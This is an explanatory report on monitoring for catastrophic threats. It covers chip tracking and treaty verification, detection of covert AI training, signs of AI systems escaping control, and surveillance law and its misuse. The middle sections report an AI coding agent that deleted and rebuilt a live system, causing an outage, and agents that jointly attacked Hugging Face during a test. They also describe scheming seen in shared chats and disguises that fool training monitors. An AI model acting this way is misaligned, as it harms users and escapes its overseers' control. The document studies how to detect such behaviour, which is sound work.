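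A registry would have to start with the chips that companies have already sold. Epoch AI used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but it found the buildings that house only 15 per cent. It was looking only for large sites, and a government with access to sales records could do better. Koopmanschap and Barten still expect about a million chips to remain unaccounted for.

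American limits on selling advanced chips to China show how badly tracking can work when the buyer's government does not cooperate. The American think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, though the true number could have been from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total through 2025 at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's computing power.

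Trade records show only a small part of this. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 diverted shipments worth about US$13.4 million. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought restricted chips for about US$30,000 per chip. At that price, the 50 shipments would have contained about 440 chips, less than a thousandth of Epoch AI's median estimate. Indictments and press investigations cover far more, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents.

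A registry also needs a way to confirm that chips stay where their owners registered them. In one proposal, each chip replies to coded messages from a trusted server. Signals travel about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. This check could reveal that a chip had left for another continent, but not that it had moved to another building in the same city. It also fails if somebody copies the secret key that identifies the chip.

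The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has described a US–China agreement called Plan A that would track chips and move them into data centres open to each other's auditors. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the plan, reports an estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The project also estimates that if China started a year before the deal, it could divert 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without the United States getting unambiguous evidence, according to a reader who quotes the range in a comment on *Additional research for Plan A*.

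Even the lower percentage, 0.1 per cent of 20.2 million chips, is about 20,000 chips, more than Meta used for Llama 3. The upper figure is about 280,000. The project expects that such a covert effort would need more than a decade to gain a decisive military advantage. Both estimates depend heavily on judgement. They assume that the United States carries out its side competently, and the project says that its members disagreed about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

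### Checking declared sites

Even when inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to check how the chips are used. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty that requires continuous checks at declared sites. If inspectors can't be sure that the chips are being used within the rules, the operator must switch them off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. The paper compares this with the rule that American slaughterhouses can't operate unless a government inspector is there.

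Switching chips off is fairly easy to verify, but it also stops their lawful use. Metering their power might allow that use to continue, because it could show whether the chips are training a model or answering users' questions. During training, chips alternate between heavy computation and communication with one another, so a data centre's power use rises and falls about once a second. Answering questions doesn't produce the same steady rhythm.

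*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested this idea on simulated data. The software detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training from five-minute recordings, with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. A day contains 288 such recordings, so inspectors who treated each one separately would get about three false alarms a day from every site. Combining a whole day's recordings reduced the false-positive rate to 0.1 per cent per site per day. At that rate, 500 sites would produce about one false alarm every two days.

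They then tried eight disguises. Only one worked well against the software, and over a full day the software still caught at least 87 per cent of the runs that used it. In small training experiments, that disguise also required 93 to 267 per cent more computing for the same result. A run that should take 30 days would take 58 to 110 on the same chips, giving inspectors more time to catch it.

These results are promising, but Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre, and other equipment with a similar rhythm could cause false alarms. They also tested only disguises they had devised themselves, and a government with billions of dollars at stake might invent a better one.

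Researchers have tested closer measurements on real hardware. Kimpson and colleagues cite one experiment in which a probe on a chip's power cables identified training with 97 per cent accuracy. Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings from the chips' own sensors and tested the method against five rounds of attempts to defeat it. Kimpson and colleagues report that this method was 98.2 per cent accurate, falling to between 43 and 87 per cent for the hardest disguised cases. Using the chips' sensors to verify a treaty would mean trusting hardware that the operator controls, which an external meter avoids.

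*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes monitoring the data that enters and leaves a site, to stop the operator from secretly sending out a trained system. Devices on every cable would compute hashes, the short codes that internet companies use to match images. An auditor could later demand the original data and check that it produced the same hashes. This is only a design. Inspectors would also need to make sure that nobody carried the trained system out on a disk.

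Cloud companies, which rent out chips, could monitor their customers as banks do. A customer might split a large training run into smaller jobs to stay below a reporting limit, just as money launderers split cash deposits. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) concludes that cloud companies could probably detect this at a practical cost. That conclusion depends on assumptions about what the companies can observe. Seferis and Fist also discuss future changes in AI workloads that could defeat their method.

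Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary of Plan A, estimate that the monitoring hardware would cost 0.1 to 1 per cent as much as a new data centre. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the technology would take one or two years to get ready.

### When training becomes cheaper or spreads out

The computing needed to train a given AI system falls as methods improve. If it fell by two-thirds every year, a system that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 10,000 in two years and 1,000 in four. Better chips would shrink the site further. Governments could lower the treaty's limit, but inspectors would then have to find computing sites that look like hospitals. Astral Codex Ten accepts that an agreement between governments that don't trust each other would become impossible once university-grade equipment was enough for the training.

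A developer can also split training across several sites. The chips normally exchange so much data that they need to be close together. *Import AI 398* (Clark, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind method that makes training across separate data centres use network capacity about 100 times more efficiently. Ten thousand chips could then, in principle, occupy 100 small buildings instead of one large one.

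MIRI, an American research institute that favours a halt to advanced AI development, argues in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* that an illicit training operation spread across many sites would be hard to keep secret. It assumes a treaty has already moved most chips into monitored sites, leaving few for a violator to spread around. MIRI thinks the operation would need tens of thousands of small sites, with technicians visiting each one.

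If 1,000 technicians each had a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting the project, and decided independently, the chance of at least one report would be over 99 per cent. With 100 technicians, it would be about 39 per cent. But people who fear prison do not decide independently. Thousands of people worked in the Soviet biological weapons programme, and foreign governments still badly underestimated it until 1989. MIRI wants the treaty to reward and protect whistleblowers, which would help most in countries that whistleblowers could safely leave.

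It also proposes inspecting both suspicious places and places chosen at random. Under the chemical weapons treaty, no government has ever risked accusing another by requesting a challenge inspection. Random inspections avoid this problem because they require no accusation. But they would rarely find a few small buildings in a large country unless some other clue narrowed the search.

### Looking for AI systems outside human control

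Chip monitoring does little about an AI system that is already running in an ordinary data centre and starts doing things its operators never intended. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) asked whether outsiders could detect this from open-source intelligence (information they can collect without secret methods). They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 14 experts from fields such as cybersecurity, AI safety and nuclear non-proliferation. The paper lists 12 signs and rates how feasible each is to observe and how useful it would be.

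Only two signs rate highly on both. One is a conversation, shared by a user, in which an AI system manipulates people or pursues a goal against instructions. The other is a system that does far more than its task requires, or uses very sophisticated methods for a trivial purpose. The other signs include unexpected connections to other computers, unusual purchases by an institution and access keys leaked in public code. Activity that runs nonstop for days has the lowest value because it is easy to imitate.

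The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, already looks for signs of AI scheming in conversations that people share publicly. Bollinger and colleagues report that it analysed more than 183,000 of these conversations and found 698 credible incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026, or about one in 260. The monthly number of incidents rose almost fivefold. People are more likely to share a conversation when the AI does something strange, so these figures don't show how common such behaviour is. The increase may partly reflect more users or more interest in the subject.

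The second sign, doing far more than a task requires, would probably produce many false alarms. For example, a programming assistant that rewrites a whole file when someone asks it to correct one line is annoying but not dangerous.

The experts had the most confidence in a different method, watching network traffic to the few cloud companies that run the most capable models. An agent that depends on one of those models has to contact the company for each step of its reasoning. Bollinger and colleagues claim that outsiders could monitor this traffic without special access, but acknowledge that the cloud companies are the ones who can see it. So outsiders would need those companies to share data. Even with that data, they would miss an agent that runs an open-weight model on a private computer.

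One interviewee said that "loss of control" is still poorly defined and covers a very wide range of events. Bollinger and colleagues add that the term fits both a chatbot that evades a safety rule and a superintelligent system that resists being switched off. Several interviewees suggested that detecting the more serious cases would require data from industry. Bollinger and colleagues conclude that open sources alone can't detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence. They had no confirmed cases to test their list on, so the ratings are expert judgements, not measured detection rates.

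Their main example of the problem is an Amazon Web Services programming agent that received a routine repair task in December 2025. It decided to delete and rebuild the system that customers were using, which caused a 13-hour outage. An outside observer would probably have noticed nothing until the service failed.

### A week to trace an attack

Even the company that runs an agent may take days to notice what the agent has done. AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out during a test of their hacking abilities, according to its technical report on the incident.

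It is hard to blame the delay on a lack of evidence. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. An outside observer would have had much less evidence than OpenAI did.

Although one incident can't establish how long detection usually takes, this one suggests that companies should use software to check their agents' messages as they are sent and pause the agents when something looks wrong, without waiting for a person to investigate. Pausing a test by mistake wastes only some computing time, so a company could accept many false alarms.

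## Legal authority, misuse and public response

OpenAI can pause its own agents without anyone's permission, but stopping a person takes legal authority. A surveillance system needs separate powers to collect data, search it, share what it finds and intervene, and these powers often belong to different organisations. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI had the messages and could search and share them, but it could not have searched the teenager's home.

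The law may also treat each power differently. A government may be allowed to buy records that it would need a warrant to demand, and a company may be allowed to report a user whom the police have no grounds to arrest.

### Phone records and the Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches. Police generally need a warrant from a judge to search for evidence of a crime. To get one, they must show probable cause, meaning good reason to expect evidence, and describe exactly what they will search. Courts long held that people lose this protection for information they give to a company, such as the phone numbers they dial. The government used this "third-party doctrine" to help justify the NSA's collection of call records.

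In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply the third-party doctrine to records of which cell towers a phone has used, because they show nearly everywhere its owner goes. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains that *Carpenter* covered days or months of such records. That left open whether a few hours of location data from a technology company was also protected.

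The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that it does in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). After a man robbed a credit union in Virginia in 2019, police had no suspect. They obtained a "geofence" warrant, which ordered Google to search its location records for every phone within 150 metres of the building, an area of about seven hectares. Google first supplied an hour of data without names. The police narrowed the list, received two hours of data on the remaining phones, then narrowed the list again and obtained three names. One was Okello Chatrie, whom prosecutors charged with the robbery.

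Five justices joined the opinion that obtaining this data was a search, and a sixth agreed with the result. The Court left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid at each step. The opinion compares location history to emails, documents and photographs, which people regard as their own even when a company stores them. Chatbot conversations seem similar, but an order for laboratory supplies is closer to a bank record, which the Court described as "qualitatively different" from location data. Courts will have to settle both points, but on this reasoning the police could probably get a plotter's purchase records more easily than his chatbot conversations.

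Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 of them in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. These warrants are much better suited to solving crimes than to preventing them, because the police start with a place and time at which the culprit was almost certainly present. They don't yet have either when someone is still planning an attack.

In July 2025, Google moved location histories from its own servers to users' phones and told the Court that it could no longer answer such warrants. Even if the police win the argument over the 2019 warrant, they may be unable to use another one like it, because such searches depend on someone having collected the data in one place.

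### Buying data and volunteering it

American agencies can avoid some of these limits by buying data. Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026) reports that the government may legally buy personal data from brokers without a warrant. Don Bell of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, compares this to a police officer paying a landlord to let him into a tenant's flat. *Chatrie* concerned data that the police had demanded, so it did not directly settle whether they may buy the same kind of data.

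H.R. 8470, a House bill, would require probable cause before federal law enforcement could access Americans' private digital data. It has been in committee since April 2026, according to Banner and Backbone's *Will Congress Renew Warrantless Spying Before Democrats Take Over?* A ban on buying data would hardly hinder investigators who already have a suspect and enough evidence for a warrant. It would mainly stop them from searching everyone's data, the kind of search that produces the most false alarms.

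Companies can also volunteer information. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids email and similar services from giving the contents of messages to the government without legal process. An exception allows, but does not oblige, a company to disclose them if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure "without delay".

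This wording may partly explain why companies look for imminent threats. A teenager who writes about shootings eight months before an attack may be dangerous without creating an emergency that day. It is unclear how far a law from 1986 covers chatbots, and a company may be able to rely on the consent users give in its terms of service. A clearer rule for serious but less urgent threats would help companies more than it would help someone planning an attack.

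After an attack, whether a company hands over a user's chats can depend on who requests them. British Columbia's attorney general says OpenAI refused to give the province the Tumbler Ridge chat history. But Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* reports that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), which used legal process, said every company it asked had complied. Both accounts can be true, because a criminal investigator has powers that a provincial government suing the company lacks.

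### Section 702 after its lapse

Section 702, the power to collect foreigners' messages, lapsed on 12 June 2026. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had credited it with providing the first clue in about 30 cases. Associated Press' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) reports that members of both parties had blocked a temporary extension. But Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* explains that existing court orders let the NSA continue collecting until 17 March 2027.

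Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told Congress in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected. He still wants a quick renewal because he fears that internet companies will refuse to cooperate. Because most of the surveillance has continued, its contribution can't yet be judged from the lapse.

In April, the House voted 235 to 191 to renew the power for three years. The bill would require FBI lawyers to approve searches for Americans' information, require monthly reviews of every such search, and make it a crime to knowingly break the search rules. In June, the Senate voted 52 to 47 against considering the bill. As of late November, supporters hoped to attach a renewal to a larger bill before Democrats took control of Congress in January.

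The dispute is mostly about searching the collected messages, because collection aimed at foreigners also picks up messages from Americans who write to them. Agents can search the database for an American's messages without a warrant, and reformers want to require one. Agency leaders object because, if agents needed probable cause first, they could no longer use the database to check a weak suspicion.

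The 2009 subway plot suggests that a warrant rule would leave some of the most useful surveillance intact. The NSA found Najibullah Zazi by reading an al-Qaeda courier's email, without searching for Zazi's name. His message would probably have been enough to get a warrant for further searches. One case can't show how often a warrant rule would block a useful search. The agencies could help answer that by publishing how many of their successes began with a search for an American's name.

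### European limits

The European Court of Human Rights, whose rulings bind Britain, decided in *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021) that bulk interception does not in itself violate the right to privacy. But the court required independent authorisation in advance, independent supervision while the interception runs, and a way to challenge it afterwards. Britain's earlier system failed this test, partly because a minister authorised the interception and analysts could search for a particular person without separate approval.

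The EU's Court of Justice has been stricter about collection. In rulings since 2014, it has barred governments from making phone and internet companies keep everybody's traffic and location records to fight crime. Governments may order this for a limited period when their country faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable. They may also order companies to keep records for particular people or places to fight serious crime.

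These rulings protect people nobody has reason to suspect, but they also limit what investigators can learn about the past. If a government detects a threat in June and then orders companies to keep records, it may never see a plotter's call records from March, when he was recruiting accomplices, unless a company kept them for billing or some other purpose.

The EU's AI Act allows police to use live facial recognition in public places only to find missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack, or to locate suspects in serious crimes that the act lists. National law must also allow the use, and a judge or independent authority must normally approve it first. London's watchlists, which include many people wanted by the courts, would probably have to be narrower under these rules.

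The act also bans AI systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. Police may still use AI to help them assess a person if the system relies on objective facts linked to criminal activity. Intelligence agencies have much more freedom, because the act does not cover systems used only for national security.

### Duties to report threats

None of the new American and Canadian laws and bills aimed at chatbots clearly requires a company to tell the police about a dangerous user. Canada's Bill C-34, introduced on 10 June 2026, comes closest. CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026) reports that the bill was not yet law in late September, but quotes a law professor who expected it to pass.

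According to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026), the bill would require a chatbot to interrupt the conversation immediately if a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure somebody, and to direct the user to a crisis service where a person is available. The company would also have to publish a safety plan that assesses its risks and the effectiveness of its measures. According to McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34*, it would have to describe any procedure it has for contacting the police and disclose how often it uses that procedure. These disclosures would include some of the figures OpenAI has not promised to publish.

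Companies will probably interrupt many innocent users, because a regulator could fine them up to C$10 million or 3 per cent of global revenue, whichever is greater. A person in crisis may welcome help from a counsellor, but an interruption also warns a determined attacker, as OpenAI's own milder measures do.

Lawyers and campaigners disagree about how much monitoring Bill C-34 would require. Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* indicates that companies would not have to search proactively for harmful content. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that a company can't recognise the conversations it must interrupt without examining every lawful one, and warns that people may avoid asking about history, extremism or mental health. A chatbot has to process every message anyway, so interrupting a conversation would add little intrusion, but keeping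 flagged conversations and showing them to staff would add much more.

Bruno (2026) argues in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?* that a rule to report every disturbing conversation would threaten privacy and overwhelm the police. He objects equally to a private reporting threshold that nobody can examine. Publishing the threshold in detail would help attackers stay below it, but a regulator could confidentially inspect a sample of cases and publish only how often it disagreed with the company.

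NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that no US federal law governs AI systems or their developers. The general duty to report child abuse material still applies to them. Twelve states have passed laws on "companion" chatbots, which are designed for ongoing social conversation. According to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), the laws' common themes are disclosure that the user is talking to an AI, protection of minors, crisis procedures and a ban on posing as a licensed professional, but do not include reporting threats to the police.

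National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* reports that the state's newest law requires action when a threat of suicide or self-harm is credible and imminent. This is a sensible priority because suicide is far more common than mass murder, but the law does little about users who threaten other people.

The European Union's Digital Services Act already imposes a broader duty. A hosting service that learns of information suggesting a serious threat to someone's life or safety must promptly inform the authorities if it suspects a crime has happened or is likely. The duty covers companies that store users' content, such as social media platforms. It is less clear whether it covers private conversations with a chatbot, and a ruling that it does could create a reporting duty for those conversations in 27 countries without new legislation.

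### When a correct flag permits no action

Suppose the software from the imagined national search correctly flags a man who is preparing an attack. Only about one in a thousand of the people it flags is a plotter, so the flag alone would not persuade a judge to approve a search of his home. Courts don't define probable cause as a percentage, but if it required a 30 per cent chance, the police would need further evidence that multiplied the odds of his being a plotter by about 430.

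Police may be unable to get the evidence that would justify a search without carrying out the search. Renting a workshop, buying laboratory equipment and reading about epidemics are all lawful. Investigators can check public registers and talk to a supplier or a neighbour, but a careful plotter will have prepared a cover story for all of them. Accurate software would still be useful if it showed police where to ask questions, although many investigations would go no further than those questions.

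One remedy is to make preparation a crime, as Japan did with sarin after the Tokyo attack and as Britain now proposes for planning a mass killing. Such a law usually has to rely on intent to distinguish someone planning an attack from someone writing a novel about one. Purchase records are poor evidence of intent. A long conversation with a chatbot can be better evidence because it may contain a plan, a motive and a date, but it may also be fiction.

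Licensing avoids much of the difficulty of proving a buyer's intentions. If buyers need a licence for a dangerous material, a supplier can simply refuse anyone without one. This works best for materials with few lawful users. It would be much more disruptive for equipment that every school laboratory needs.

Different rules in different places leave gaps. Canada's bill excludes private messaging, so it would probably not cover the Discord messages that the Tumbler Ridge shooter allegedly exchanged with an accomplice. DNA-screening rules have similar gaps, within the United States and between countries. Even when two countries want to act, a referral may have to pass through several offices. If a company, a foreign police force and a ministry each take two days to pass it on, local officers lose six days of lead time.

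A gap matters less when the company operates in many countries. OpenAI was able to report a farmer in Brazil through the FBI because the company and the FBI are both American. A smaller provider in an uncooperative country might have no reason to report him and no officials willing to pass on a report.

### Misuse of the data

Officials who can search surveillance data for plotters can also search it for anyone else. Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public* quotes a letter in which more than two dozen advocacy groups list past abuses of Section 702. The groups say officials used it to look for information on protesters, members of Congress, journalists and 19,000 donors to a single congressional campaign. They want stricter rules and have chosen examples that support their case. Still, 19,000 is a large number of people to search for in a database meant for foreign intelligence,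 especially since few of the donors are likely to be foreign agents.

FBI director Kash Patel says the special court that oversees this surveillance has found that over 99 per cent of the bureau's searches complied with the rules. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* disputes the impression this gives, citing press reports of an unreleased ruling in which the court criticised agencies for using filtering tools to find Americans' messages without logging those searches.

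If the reports are right, the compliance rate leaves out searches that staff run through filters. Suppose the FBI logs 10,000 searches and 100 break the rules, for a rate of 99 per cent. If staff also ran 10,000 unlogged searches through the filters and all of them broke the rules, the true rate would be just under 50 per cent. Nobody has published the number of unlogged searches, so the true rate could be anywhere from slightly to far lower than the official one. Auditors would need records from the computer system itself, because staff may not realise that filtering counts as a search.

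Licence-plate cameras create a similar risk at thousands of local police forces. Each camera records the plate, time and place of every passing car, and officers can search these records to see where a car has been. Mother Jones reports that there are 120,000 cameras from one company, Flock, on American roads. When a force shares its data, officers from other forces can also track its residents.

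Officers in several states have used plate readers to follow former partners. In 2025, a sheriff's office in Texas searched cameras across the country for a woman who had ended her pregnancy. Researchers have also found live feeds from some Flock cameras open to anyone on the internet. These cases show how the networks can be misused, but not how often, because an officer who enters "investigation" as the reason for a search leaves the same log entry whether he is looking for a burglary suspect or a former partner.

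Such officers are easier to deter than plotters, because officers have careers to lose. Suppose an auditor checks a random 1 per cent of searches and always recognises an improper one. By the inspection game formula, an officer does better to behave if being caught would hurt him more than 99 times as much as a single improper search would benefit him. Losing his job and pension could easily hurt him that much. If he searched for the same woman 50 times, his chance of being caught would rise to about 39 per cent.

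Random audits can restrain a jealous officer, but they fail if superiors order the misuse or decline to punish it. A government that wants to monitor its opponents can replace the auditor. A power that seems safe under one government remains available to the next, and the letter emphasises that members of Congress can't know who the next president will be.

### AI in British intelligence agencies

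Outsiders can rarely check intelligence agencies even this well. The campaign group Privacy International spent a year trying to find out how Britain's agencies use AI, and published its findings in November 2026. The group's *What are the dangers of Intelligence Agencies using AI tools for surveillance?* explains that British freedom-of-information law does not let people request information from the agencies.

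Speeches by the directors of GCHQ, which intercepts communications, and MI6, the foreign intelligence service, show that both agencies use AI to analyse very large amounts of data. The paper infers from what British police and foreign agencies do that British agencies are probably also using AI to map relationships, analyse sentiment, track and predict movements, and identify targets, often with software from private companies.

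These inferences are plausible, but they can't establish how accurate the software is, whether it has stopped an attack, or how many innocent people it has flagged. Privacy International worries that agencies are moving from investigating known threats to predicting unknown ones. If so, they are moving from the method with the better record to the one in which low base rates cause the most false alarms, and the public has no way to learn how agencies handle those alarms.

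It also reports significant gaps in the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the main British law on surveillance, and broad exemptions from data protection law for national security. Part of the difficulty is that an AI model can retain information from its training data. A rule that makes an agency delete a database after a year achieves less if a model trained on the database still contains some of its information.

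Secrecy also makes it hard for courts to apply their own tests. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) explains that under the Canadian constitution, a law authorising a search may intrude on privacy no more than reasonably necessary. A court can hardly judge whether scanning a million people was necessary without knowing how many plotters the scan found and how many a narrower search would have found. Agencies could give judges these figures in confidence if they have measured them.

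### Whether surveillance changes behaviour

People may change what they read when they think somebody is watching. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney counted visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's disclosures became public. Visits fell suddenly then, and the earlier upward trend reversed.

The timing fits a chilling effect, but visit counts don't reveal who stopped reading or why. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably increased interest in such articles shortly before the disclosures, which would make the later fall look larger. The study also measures only visits to an encyclopaedia, and someone who avoids looking up a terrorist group may still call the police about a neighbour.

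The economists Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch studied the longer-term effects of surveillance in East Germany. They compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of administrative borders, where the Stasi had recruited different numbers of informers. After reunification, people in counties with more informers had less trust in other people and in institutions. Those counties also had lower incomes, more unemployment and fewer self-employed people.

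Comparing neighbouring counties rules out many other explanations, since places a few kilometres apart tend to have similar economies. The comparison works only if the counties did not differ in some other way that also affected trust and income. The Stasi recruited people's friends and colleagues as informers, and it could ruin the lives of those they reported. Software that checks orders for DNA does neither, so the study is better evidence about the harm done by a police state than about the harm done by screening.

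Evidence on what the public will accept is mixed. The Finns in the travel-screening survey tolerated many false alarms. In the November 2026 US elections, however, several cities voted to remove Flock cameras or to require public approval for new ones, according to Mother Jones. A vote has more practical effect than a survey answer, but the cities that hold such votes are likely to be those where people were already angry.

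None of this evidence measures tips, which matter most for detection. Teachers, relatives and insiders have supplied some of the best warnings. One insider, a defector, exposed the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme. If tips led the police to 40 of every 100 plots and new software independently detected 10 per cent of plots, together they would find 46. But if the software also made people so distrustful that tips led to a sixth fewer plots, or about 33, the total would fall back to about 40, the same as without the software.

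Software that detected half of all plots would be worth having even if the public stopped giving tips. The risk that lost tips outweigh what a system detects is greatest for weak systems that many people notice and dislike. A police force could measure the loss of tips by comparing how often the public reports crimes in similar towns with and without a new camera network. People may stop reporting car thefts simply because they expect the cameras to have recorded them, so the force would need to count reports of crimes that the cameras can't see.

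### Designs that reveal less

Some of the conflict comes from collecting and searching more data than the task requires. DNA suppliers can avoid this by using a form of encrypted matching to check orders against a secret list of dangerous sequences without showing the orders to whoever keeps the list. Baum, Berlips and colleagues described a free screening system that does this.

In a basic version, the supplier turns a fragment of the order into a number h. It picks a random number r and sends the list-keeper hʳ, which conceals h. The list-keeper raises this to a secret power k and returns hʳᵏ. The supplier then removes r, which leaves hᵏ, and checks whether hᵏ appears on a list of dangerous fragments encoded with the same k. The encoding prevents the supplier from reading the list.

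All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime number, which makes r and k very hard to work out. As a small example, suppose the prime is 23, h is 2, r is 3 and k is 5. The supplier sends 2³ = 8, and the list-keeper returns the remainder of 8⁵, which is 16. Raising 16 to the fourth power reverses the supplier's use of r and leaves a remainder of 9. The list-keeper's code for the same fragment is the remainder of 2⁵ = 32, which is also 9, so the codes match.

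Encrypted matching protects customers whose orders match nothing, but it doesn't make a match more likely to be correct. Changing one letter of a DNA fragment produces a completely different code, so the list has to include the likely variants. That is manageable for DNA from known pathogens but would not work for threats in conversation, because nobody can list every way of describing a plan to kill people.

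Other designs limit searches or make them easier to check. The table shows which are in use.

| Design | Status in late 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted matching of DNA orders | In use by some suppliers | Misses sequences that are not on the list |
| Withholding names until the last step of a phone-location search | Used in geofence warrants until Google moved the data | Police still receive data on innocent people's movements |
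| Matching images on the user's phone before encryption | Proposed | The owner can't easily check what is on the list |
| Monthly review of FBI searches for Americans | Passed by the House, not the Senate | Misses searches that nobody logged |
| A warrant before searching for Americans in Section 702 data | Proposed | Could block checks on weak suspicions |
| Access for approved researchers to chatbot companies' data | Proposed in Canada's Bill C-34 | Depends on regulations that nobody has written |

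Withholding names lets police rule out most people without learning who they are. But the owner of a phone that spends every night at one house is easy to identify even without a name. The protection also depends on someone refusing to supply names too early. Google helped design the three steps and could insist on them, but an agency that buys the same data from a broker may be able to skip them.

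Surveillance is easier to limit to a narrow purpose when the data have few other uses. An official who wanted to harass campaign donors would learn almost nothing from a system that compares DNA orders with known pathogens. He could learn a great deal from a database of private messages or car journeys, so a promise to use that database only against terrorists needs much stronger protection. Independent auditors can provide some of that protection if they can see every search and the government can't dismiss them for reporting what they find.
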